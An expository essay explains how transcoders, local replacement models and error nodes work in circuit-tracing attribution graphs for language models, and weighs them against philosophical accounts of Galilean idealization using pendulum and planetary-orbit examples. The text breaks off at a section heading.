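# Error nodes in attribution graphs and the idealization they record

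## How transcoders, replacement models and error nodes work

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that analyzes the internal computations of neural networks. A researcher picks one prompt and one output, replaces some of the model's components with approximations that are easier for people to read, and draws an attribution graph, which shows how the readable units influence one another between prompt and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the version that much later work builds on. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they applied it to a small research model of 18 layers and to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

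Each substitute only approximates the original component, so their outputs differ somewhat at each layer and for each word or word fragment of the prompt. The researcher adds this difference to the graph as a separate node, called an error node. Error nodes influence other nodes just as the readable ones do, but because of how the graph is built, nobody can say what they stand for and no arrows lead into them.

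### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and then revises that list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on every position separately. Circuit tracing is possible because each part adds its output to the numbers already there, a point that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, take as their starting point. For one token at one layer:

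new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Since nothing overwrites it, the state at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP parts, and one can ask how much each of them contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

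Adding up contributions is easy as long as every step is linear, meaning that the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects. Only some steps in a transformer are linear. An attention head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much each earlier position counts for the present one. This step is nonlinear. The head then multiplies the state at each earlier position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights, which is linear once the weights are given. Before each attention or MLP part, the model also divides the state by a measure of its size. This step, called normalization, is nonlinear. The MLP is nonlinear too. In its simplest form, it multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those activations by a second matrix.

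### Neurons and sparse features

Many neurons are hard to use as units of explanation, even though the network consists of them, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues give the usual reason, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron carries parts of many concepts.

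Sparse features are meant to undo the smearing. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. It encodes an activation (the vector of numbers at some point in the model) as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are nonzero, then rebuilds the activation from those few. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes using many features at once. The resulting features often correspond to something a person can describe, such as a surname or a plural subject.

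The early evidence for features was strong. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects ("The parents ... are"). Fewer than 100 nodes built from SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Crowdworkers also rated the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

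The argument from compactness has since become weaker. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits for the same kind of agreement task about a hundred times smaller. With a better way of scoring each neuron's contribution as well, some 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the behavior almost completely, and the circuits were about as small as those from SAEs on the MLP's outputs. The argument from readability still stands, since each neuron in a small circuit may respond to many things. But graphs made of features need error nodes because features reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, while a graph made of neurons has no reconstruction error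 because neurons are the model's own parts.

### From describing an activation to imitating a computation

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. It can describe the vector that enters an MLP and the vector that leaves it, but not how the MLP computes the second from the first. Dunefsky and colleagues show that this matters for circuits because the influence of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it runs through the MLP's neurons, and its strength changes with every input. For example, we can measure how strongly a feature for Polish surnames influences a later feature in one sentence, but in another sentence the surname feature might fire and have no such effect.

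A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE and a different target. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the long, mostly empty list of feature activations, ŷ is the predicted output, the W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned constant vectors. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total activation. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

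This makes it possible to split an earlier feature's influence on a later one, at the same token, into two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every prompt. It measures how well what the earlier feature writes matches what the later one responds to.

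*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses what replacing an MLP with a transcoder achieves, given that a transcoder also contains a nonlinear function. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on neurons that nobody can interpret, and it lies between one interpretable feature and the next. A transcoder applies it to the features themselves. The nonlinearity is then inside a node, where it determines only whether that feature is active, and everything between nodes is linear.

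It is less settled whether this advantage comes with worse reconstruction. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal to or better than SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind reading of 50 features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 SAE features. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google, which report that transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. For circuit tracing, linearity between nodes matters more than a modest loss of accuracy, but any loss ends up in the error nodes.

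### Features that span several layers

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists through the model appears as a new feature at each layer, and the graph fills up with chains of near-duplicates. A deep model may also sometimes spread one step of computation over neighboring layers. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave both points as reasons for dictionaries that cover many layers at once. In their hypothetical example, describing a computation that involves three concepts takes 13 features with separate dictionaries and would take three with a cross-layer dictionary.

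The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies this idea to MLPs. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer l, Eₗ for the encoder matrix there, and D(k→l) for the decoder matrix from features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. Then the activations and the reconstruction are:

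aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimize the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction loss is ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² summed over the layers. The sparsity penalty is λ · tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ) summed over all features i, where aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature grows stronger, so it roughly counts active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder vectors to match.

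Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and left a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features with 235 active left 21.7 percent. The error depends heavily on the training method. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit that lets only the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers be active for each token. Their CLT left 27.07 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32.17 percent unexplained even though it used more features (452 on average), and 41 percent of its features had stopped firing. The error also varied widely between layers. With ten features allotted to each layer, it was 5 to 12 percent in the first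 few layers and more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19.

The size of an error node depends on both the model and the particular dictionary used to interpret it. Training another dictionary on the same model would produce different error nodes for the same prompt.

### Building the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with all the MLPs taken out and the CLT's reconstructions put in their place. Its errors accumulate across layers. A slightly wrong output at one layer gives the features at the next layer a slightly wrong input, of a kind that never occurred in their training, and their output is then further off. The replacement model was tested on prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out easy cases. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about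 half of these prompts, so it can't be the basis for explaining why the original produced a certain token.

For any one prompt, therefore, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model until it agrees with the original. The result is the local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure in most detail, for a version with one transcoder per layer, which they used on models of the Qwen-3 family. In outline:

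1. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token, record the MLP's input, its output y, the attention patterns and the numbers by which normalization divides.
2. Feed the recorded inputs to the transcoders. This yields the active features and the reconstruction ŷ at each layer and token.
3. Put ŷ in the place of each MLP output, and add the error e = y − ŷ.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their recorded values, so that they count as constants from here on.

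The third step is plain subtraction. Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions (real models have thousands) and that the MLP at some layer and token produced y = (3, 1). Two transcoder features are active there. Feature A has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.2), so it contributes (2, 0.4). Feature B has activation 1 and decoder vector (0.5, 1) and contributes (0.5, 1). Together they give ŷ = (2.5, 1.4). The error is then

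e = (3, 1) − (2.5, 1.4) = (0.5, −0.4)

and adding it to ŷ restores (3, 1). The order of the subtraction matters. Hanna and Ameisen write it the other way round in one place, but only output minus reconstruction gives back the original when one adds it.

There is one error vector for every layer and every token. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its bottom layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers, and a prompt of ten tokens has 170 error nodes. Because y and ŷ change with the prompt, all the errors must be recomputed for each new prompt.

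After the fourth step, the only nonlinearities left are those inside the features. The MLPs are gone, and the attention heads and normalization are now fixed linear maps. Information still flows between tokens through the attention heads, but the graph does not show why the heads attended where they did.

### How the edges add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. Edges start at embeddings, features and error nodes, and they end at features and logits. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the weight of the edge is

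A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is "virtual" because no such number is stored anywhere in the model. To obtain it, one takes the source's decoder vector, sends it along every linear route to the target, and forms the dot product of what arrives with the target's encoder vector. A route may run straight along the residual stream, or it may pass through one or more attention heads with their frozen weights. A CLT feature contributes to several layers, so the calculation adds up its decoder vectors for every layer before the target's. In practice one backward pass through the model, starting from the target's encoder vector, yields the weights of all edges into that target.

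An error node has no activation or decoder vector, so the calculation uses the vector e in place of both. It passes e along the linear routes and takes the dot product of the result with the target's encoder.

The preactivation of a feature is the number that goes into its JumpReLU, before the threshold applies. It equals the sum of all incoming edges:

hₜ = sum of A(s→t) over all sources s

The reason is the additive residual stream. The target's encoder multiplies the residual stream at its layer. That stream is a sum of embeddings and MLP outputs, some of them carried over from other tokens by attention. Each MLP output is in turn a sum of feature contributions and one error vector. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the preactivation falls apart into one term for each source, and those terms are the edges. Nothing is left over, because this CLT has no constant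 vectors; transcoders that do have them contribute a further constant term. (The formula as printed in *Circuit Tracing* adds up w where the definition calls for A.)

The two-dimensional example shows what this bookkeeping brings to light. Let two later features, P and Q, take their input from this one MLP and from nothing else:

| Source | Edge to P, encoder (1, 1) | Edge to Q, encoder (1, −1) |
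|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Preactivation | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The squared length of the error is 0.41, about 4 percent of the squared length of y, so the reconstruction is good by that measure. The error hardly affects P, but it supplies almost half of Q's preactivation because it happens to point in the direction to which Q's encoder is sensitive. If Q's threshold were 1.5, Q would be on in the original model and off in a model that used the reconstruction alone. The overall size of an error therefore doesn't reliably indicate its effect in a particular graph, so the graph has to show each of the error's edges separately.

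The table also helps explain why error nodes have outputs but no inputs. A feature has an encoder vector that turns earlier contributions into an activation, but an error node has no encoder. It is a constant that the researcher computed from a finished run of the original model and then inserted. Nothing upstream in the local replacement model can change it, so there is no influence for an incoming edge to represent. Ameisen and colleagues remark that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the original model, the error does depend on what came before, since both y and ŷ are functions of the MLP's input. But that dependence runs through the part of the MLP that the transcoder failed to imitate, and nobody has a readable description of that part. A path traced backward from the output therefore stops if it reaches an error node.

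### An example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with the single token "DAG". The organization is made up, so the model could not have memorized its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, which start at the tokens "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On the first, features that respond to the word "digital" feed features that promote a D as the next letter. The other two paths do the same for an A in second place and a G in third. All three feed a feature that promotes "DAG", which raises the logit of the "DAG" token. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to that logit. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym begins with N. In the original model, suppressing the features for one of the words weakened the features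 for the corresponding letter.

This account is simplified. Three separate features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and they were merged by hand because only the D matters here. The simplified diagram shows only such merged groups, the tokens and the output, while the error nodes remain in the full graph. If the transcoder had missed part of what the model computes at "Analytics", for example, the features for the letter A would receive one more arrow, from an error node at that token, and that path could not be traced back to the word. "National" is nearly absent from the graph because it has little influence on the logit. The paper suggests that it may act mainly on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

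### Where error nodes came from

The practice of counting the error as part of the circuit goes back to work on SAEs by Marks and colleagues in March 2024. They wrote each activation as x = x̂ + ε(x), the reconstruction plus an error term, and treated the error terms as nodes next to the features. For each node, whether feature or error, they measured importance by estimating how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the node took its value from a contrasting prompt. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, which was too much to ignore. Because they included the errors, they could divide a behavior completely into a share that came from features and a share that their SAEs had not yet captured.

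The first transcoder circuits, published a few months later, deliberately left out error nodes. Ge and colleagues observed that reconstruction errors have no incoming edges, classed them as "uninterpretable leaf nodes", and removed them all as the first step in isolating a circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues derived their attributions by assuming that the transcoder is a good enough substitute for the MLP. They note in an appendix that the attribution of each node is the sum of its incoming edges when the transcoder has zero error, and that error nodes like those of Marks and colleagues could be added to account for real errors. *Circuit Tracing* added error nodes and lists them among the differences between its graphs and those of the two earlier papers.

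Some later papers also use error nodes, but not all do. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its graphs contain an error node for what the transcoder misses in each MLP. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its graphs as consisting of token embeddings, active features and output logits, with each preactivation equal to the sum of the edges between them. Without error nodes, that sum can be exact for the replacement model, but it matches the original model exactly only if the transcoders reconstruct every MLP perfectly.

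## Galilean idealization and what makes an idealization controlled

Researchers accept some errors in how a replacement model reproduces the original because the replacement is easier to interpret. Physicists make the same tradeoff when they treat a planet as a point, and economists make it when they assume that buyers know everything. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about when to trust conclusions from such models.

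### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

An idealization is a deliberate simplification or distortion of something complicated to make it easier to calculate with or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of motion on a frictionless ice rink. Real ice has a little friction, so the model is false in that respect.

An abstraction leaves things out without falsifying anything. For example, a model of the solar system that gives only the position of each planet over time omits their colors and temperatures. The ice-rink model also leaves something out, but it is an idealization, because omitting friction makes the total force on a skater wrong, whereas omitting the color of the ice introduces no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nancy Cartwright and some others use "abstraction" more broadly, allowing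 it to neglect a factor that matters causally. By the stricter usage, a transcoder idealizes, because it misstates the MLP's output.

Approximation is harder to tell apart from idealization, since both involve being slightly wrong. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposes to separate them by asking whether a second system has come into play. An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself. An idealization is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the thing inexactly. Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through thin air. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and k for a small friction coefficient, its speed at time t is

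v = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term accounts for nearly all of the velocity, so "v = gt" is a good approximation for the real body. The same equation is exactly true of an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, and that imaginary body is an idealization of the real one.

One can always turn an idealization back into an approximation by dropping the imaginary system and keeping the formula. The reverse, which Norton calls promotion, sometimes fails. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio for long ellipsoids, although 2.36 describes them very well. This violates the philosopher Ronald Laymon's condition on idealizations of this kind, which is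 that the closer a real system comes to the ideal one, the closer its behavior must come too.

By Norton's definitions, a transcoder's reconstruction is an approximation of one MLP's output, while the replacement model is an idealization because it is a second system that one can run. Promoting approximations to an idealization can work poorly even when no infinities are involved. Each reconstruction in the 18-layer model was a tolerable approximation, but the replacement model built from them often produced different outputs from the original model.

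### McMullin's account

The name "Galilean idealization" comes from a 1985 article of that title by the philosopher Ernan McMullin. Luo and Chua (2026) describe the article in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* as a reply to Cartwright, who had argued that explanation in physics has little to do with truth. McMullin wanted to show that scientists can use false assumptions and still learn what the world is like.

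McMullin distinguished two main forms, whose definitions Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, sets side by side. In construct idealization, scientists simplify the model and leave the world as it is. In causal idealization they simplify the world: an experimenter builds an artificial setting in which most of the usual causes are weak or absent, so that the effect of one variable on another shows clearly. Galileo did this with falling bodies. His idea was that one can understand a tangle of causes only by taking each cause separately and then combining them. A replacement model belongs with construct idealization, since the researcher simplifies a description of the network and the network itself stays the same. (In the philosophers' vocabulary, the language model is the "target" and the replacement model is the "model" of it.)

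Construct idealization can be formal or material, depending on what happens afterward. In formal idealization, scientists simplify or omit something they know to be relevant, and later put it back. In material idealization, they leave part of the object unspecified because they don't yet know what is there. Bakshi reports McMullin's example, Rutherford's model of the atom, whose unspecified parts became a research program.

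Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom illustrates the formal variety. Bohr described the electron with Newton's mechanics, although an electron close to the nucleus moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. As Luo and Chua recount, the new version accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum (lines that look single are groups of closely spaced lines) and matched Bohr's results for electrons much slower than light. The existing theory of relativity determined what to change, so Sommerfeld did not have to work it out from the spectrum.

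McMullin required corrections to an idealization to have a theoretical justification. If scientists have to correct it by "techniques for which no theoretical justification can be given", he wrote, the model is suspect "no matter how good the predictive results it may produce" (quoted in Bokulich 2017, *Models and Explanation*). A correction added only because it improves the numbers is ad hoc and doesn't support the model.

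McMullin argues that the source of a correction matters even if the corrected model predicts well, because the success of principled corrections would be a mystery if the model had merely happened to fit. Saatsi (2015) quotes this argument at length in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*. If a model of the pendulum had nothing to do with how pendulums work, there would be no reason for a term for air resistance to improve it. Such additions do tend to work, which is evidence that the model had the structure roughly right to begin with. Bakshi finds this "a cheap way out", and the complaint has some merit, because nobody can check whether a model has the structure right before trying the corrections. But the argument does explain why a correction tests the model only if it comes from theory, since a fitted correction would have succeeded whatever the model was like.

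### The pendulum

Take a weight on a string of length L. Let φ be the string's angle from the vertical, in radians. Without air resistance, and with a string that has no mass and doesn't stretch, the weight obeys

d²φ/dt² = −(g/L) sin φ

The usual next step is to replace sin φ by φ, because the two are nearly equal when the angle is small. The equation then has a simple solution, in which the period (the time for one full swing back and forth) is

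T₀ = 2π √(L/g)

According to this formula, the period is the same however far the pendulum swings. In fact a wide swing takes longer. The sine of an angle is a little less than the angle, so the force that pulls the weight back is a little weaker than the simplified equation has it. One can work out how much longer in four steps, using θ for the amplitude, the largest angle that the string reaches:

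1. The sine is a series, sin φ = φ − φ³/6 + …, and the simplification dropped everything after φ.
2. The swing is close to a cosine, φ = θ cos ωt, where ω measures how fast it goes back and forth. Since cos³x = (3 cos x + cos 3x)/4, the dropped term φ³/6 contains a part equal to (θ³/8) cos ωt, which rises and falls in step with the swing.
3. This part reduces the restoring force by the fraction θ²/8, just as if gravity were weaker by that fraction.
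4. The period varies as 1/√g, so it grows by half as much, θ²/16.

The corrected period is therefore

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ²/16)

At an amplitude of 20 degrees, θ is 0.349 radians and θ²/16 is 0.0076, so the small-angle period is about 0.76 percent too short. The next term of the series, 11θ⁴/3072, adds only another 0.005 percent.

The size of the error and the way it grows with amplitude both follow from the unsimplified equation, without any need to time a pendulum. The correction holds for every pendulum of this kind, whatever its length, on the Earth or on the Moon, because neither L nor g appears in it.

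Now suppose that an experimenter has the small-angle formula and an excellent timer but has never seen the full equation. For a pendulum one meter long, the formula gives 2.006 seconds. In a vacuum, the experimenter would find the differences in the second column:

| Amplitude | Measured minus predicted period | T₀ · θ²/16, from theory |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| 10° | 0.004 s | 0.004 s |
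| 20° | 0.015 s | 0.015 s |
| 30° | 0.035 s | 0.034 s |

The two columns hold nearly the same numbers, but they are not equally useful. The measured differences are residuals, the observed values minus the predicted ones. A string 1.5 centimeters longer than the experimenter had noted would produce the same residual at 20 degrees. A smooth curve through all four residuals would predict the period well at 15 degrees, but the experimenter would have no reason to rely on it at 80 degrees or for a pendulum built differently. In McMullin's terms, the curve is an ad hoc correction.

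A set of residuals carries more information than a single one. A string that was too long would lengthen the period by the same percentage at every amplitude, but the residuals in the table grow about fourfold each time the amplitude doubles. A good experimenter would therefore suspect the amplitude. Error nodes are also residuals, and a researcher can compute them only after running the original model.

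Whether a model counts as a Galilean idealization can depend on which of its simplifications is in question. Wayne argues in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that Galileo's own pendulum stops being a Galilean idealization once we account properly for air resistance. Galileo assumed that resistance grows in proportion to speed, which gives an equation with an exact solution. But the resistance on a real pendulum also has a part that grows with the square of the speed. With that part included, there is no exact solution, and the ordinary method of adding successive small corrections fails over long times because the corrections grow without limit. Physicists instead use a method that assumes from the outset that the size and timing of the swings change slowly. Wayne regards this assumption as ad hoc because it comes from observing pendulums, not from the equation of motion.

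That verdict seems too harsh. The air resistance term in the equation has a small coefficient, and a weak force can change the swing only slowly, so the equation does give a reason for the assumption. Still, Wayne is right that the label "Galilean" doesn't apply to a model as a whole. The correction for amplitude is beyond dispute, the one for air is less secure, and a model may contain other distortions that nobody has a correction for.

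### Uranus, Mercury and the Moon

Astronomers have dealt with residuals for centuries, and their record shows how little the size of one reveals about its cause.

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus kept straying from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, uses the case to distinguish two senses in which something can make a prediction false. The wobbles in the planet's path made the prediction false by conflicting with it, but the blame lay with the assumption, which astronomers had used along with Newton's laws, that no planet existed beyond Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England dropped the assumption and calculated where another planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had named and found Neptune within one degree of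 it.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and by the modern figure it moves 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. As before, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, or perhaps a group of small bodies, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Several observers reported seeing the planet, which was named Vulcan, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra 43 arcseconds without any unseen body, so the fault in this case was in Newton's law of gravitation.

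An older residual came from an incomplete calculation, not from a hidden body or an inadequate law. In the 1740s, Newton's theory seemed to give only about half of the observed motion of the Moon's apsides, the points of its orbit nearest to and farthest from the Earth. Luo and Chua quote the astronomer John Herschel, who wrote that the discrepancy shook people's faith in the theory of gravity. Mathematicians had calculated the motion using a series, like the one for the pendulum, and had stopped after the first order. When Alexis Clairaut included the second order, he recovered the rest of the motion.

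All of these discrepancies had been measured well, but their sizes did not help anyone choose between a missing body, a false law and an unfinished calculation. Their shapes helped somewhat. Luo and Chua, following the philosopher Teru Miyake, describe residuals as "structured disagreement": an intermittent residual suggests an intermittent cause, while a steady drift suggests a different kind of cause. Mercury's residual was a steady drift, and Vulcan, a proposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, would have matched it exactly if given a suitable mass and orbit, just as Neptune matched the residual of Uranus. Astronomers distinguished the two cases with evidence from outside the residuals, when they looked through their telescopes and saw Neptune but not Vulcan.

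### Can one put back what was taken out?

McMullin assumes that modelers can restore what they removed. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, deny that this is generally possible. They think philosophers misunderstand how scientists build models. In their view, scientists often start with something simple and add to it, and rarely start with the full situation and strip it down. In those cases, there are no removed details to restore.

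Knuuttila and Morgan, who draw most of their examples from economics, describe four kinds of work that making a model more realistic may require. One is recomposing the model. An added cause may interact with the causes already in the model, so that those have to change too, and factors that are negligible individually may not be negligible together. Another is reformulating the model, because its mathematics may depend on a simplification. For example, a well-known economic model of saving divides the population into a working generation and a retired one. Adding a generation of children would make the model more realistic but harder to handle.

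The third, concretizing, means giving abstract concepts a definite content. The economist Frank Knight imagined a person with perfect knowledge and foresight. Making this person realistic takes more than adding some ignorance. Knight himself came to see that a being who already knows everything has no need to reason and is in effect a slot machine, so a realistic version would also have to include intelligence. The last, situating, means fitting a model to one place. A program against poverty may work in one region and fail in the next, so the model behind it needs a new adjustment for each. The error terms of a local replacement model are an extreme case of this, because they fit only a single prompt.

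Some philosophers hold that certain idealizations can never be removed. The standard example is the theory of phase transitions, such as boiling, in which physicists let the number of molecules go to infinity. Robert Batterman argues that the explanation depends on this infinite limit and that no finite correction can replace it. Norton disagrees because physicists use only the limits of certain properties as the number of molecules grows. In his view, they are describing a large finite system inexactly, and the explanation doesn't involve an infinite system. If he is right, the example involves an approximation and there is no idealization to remove.

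Luo and Chua concede to Knuuttila and Morgan that nobody has ever removed an idealization, if that means arriving at a complete and true description of the target, since even the best theories in physics break down somewhere. But they think scientists never needed to meet that standard. To justify a model, it is enough to show that it comes close to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized, in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. This does not require a proof of convergence. They find several practices in physics that meet this weaker standard.

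One of them stays within a single family of models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the assumption that its molecules have no volume and don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation has a number for each of these neglected features, a for the attraction and b for the volume:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Setting a and b to zero in the van der Waals equation gives the ideal gas law, so comparing them shows that the simpler law is a good approximation at low pressure and high temperature. The comparison is still useful even though the van der Waals equation is not exactly true of any gas.

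Sometimes no such numbers are available. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and for a long time physicists suspected that the singularity at the center, where the theory breaks down, was a product of that assumption. Nobody could remove the symmetry gradually, because the equations were too hard to solve without it. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used mathematics that did not require symmetry and proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Luo and Chua count this as justification for the older models, but only for their prediction of singularities. They make a similar case for arguments transferred from one field to another, such as the argument that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves in the relevant ways.

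Luo and Chua's most contentious proposal is that measured residuals alone can partly justify a model, without a theory to explain them, if they keep shrinking as scientists refine the model and do so across many kinds of experiment. McMullin would have called this saving the appearances. He criticized quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, because physicists removed infinite quantities by a procedure they could not justify. Freeman Dyson admitted in 1949 that the best argument for it was the success of its applications. Physicists found a theoretical justification in the 1970s, and Luo and Chua find it absurd to say that they had no good reason to trust the theory before then.

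Luo and Chua are persuasive on that case, because the agreement was extraordinarily precise and kept improving. Another of their examples is weaker. The Ising model, a grid of elements that each point up or down, became a respected model of how liquids and gases behave near the critical point, where the difference between them disappears. In the 1960s it gave a value of about 5.2 for a number that describes this behavior, while experiments suggested 4.2 and the older theories gave 3. The model's error of 1.0 was only slightly smaller than the older theories' error of 1.2, so its support comes from later refinements that brought the figures closer together. Luo and Chua agree that one successful prediction is weak evidence without a history of refinement. They also accept that refinement can fail. Bohr's model fit the data very well at first, but further experiments revealed discrepancies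 that no refinement could remove, and physicists gave it up.

### Four tests for a controlled idealization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors call Galilean idealizations "controlled" because the distorting assumptions can be removed one after another. Knuuttila and Morgan's objections imply that this standard is too demanding in most cases. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar, whom they cite, offers a more modest standard, under which an idealization is controllable if scientists can use theory to determine how, and by how much, their conclusions about the model will differ from what they find in the real system.

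A controlled idealization is not necessarily harmless. As Bokulich explains, Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. An idealization may be harmless by luck, without anyone being in a position to know it. The small-angle formula is off by 3 percent for a pendulum that swings 40 degrees to either side, which can do plenty of harm, but it is controlled because the equation of motion supplies the correction.

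Whether recording the error makes the replacement model a controlled idealization depends on how it does on four tests, which the cases above suggest:

1. One can identify the distortion. For the pendulum, it is the step from sin φ to φ. Before 1915, astronomers could not say what they had got wrong about Mercury.
2. One knows its size. Mercury passes this test, since astronomers had measured the excess motion long before they understood it.
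3. There is a principled route to correction. It may come from theory, as with the series for the sine, or from evidence independent of the residual, as when Galle saw Neptune. A curve through the residuals doesn't qualify, and neither does a planet that someone postulates only to absorb them.
4. One can bound its effect on the conclusion. Saatsi suggests one way to approach this, which is to ask whether the prediction would survive if the false assumption had been a different one.

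The fourth test can be applied only after specifying which conclusion is at stake. An error of 0.76 percent does not affect the claim that a one-meter pendulum takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, but a clock designed with the same formula for a pendulum with an amplitude of 20 degrees would lose 11 minutes a day. Likewise, the same error vector can be negligible for one feature and important for another, as it was for P and Q in the two-dimensional example.

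## Why the corrected model matches the original exactly, and what the match shows

On the prompt it is built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same residual stream values as the original model at every layer and token, and the same logits. The attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but the match between the two models does not by itself show that the graph also describes how the original model arrived at its output.

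The construction guarantees the match. The original model and the local replacement model start from the same embeddings. Suppose their residual streams are still identical when they reach some layer. The replacement model's attention heads use the patterns recorded from the original, so they add the same vectors as the original heads. At the MLP, adding the error to the reconstruction ŷ restores the original output. The residual streams are therefore identical after this layer too, and by the same reasoning after every later one. This argument holds for any ŷ. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

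### Dictionaries with no features and with random features

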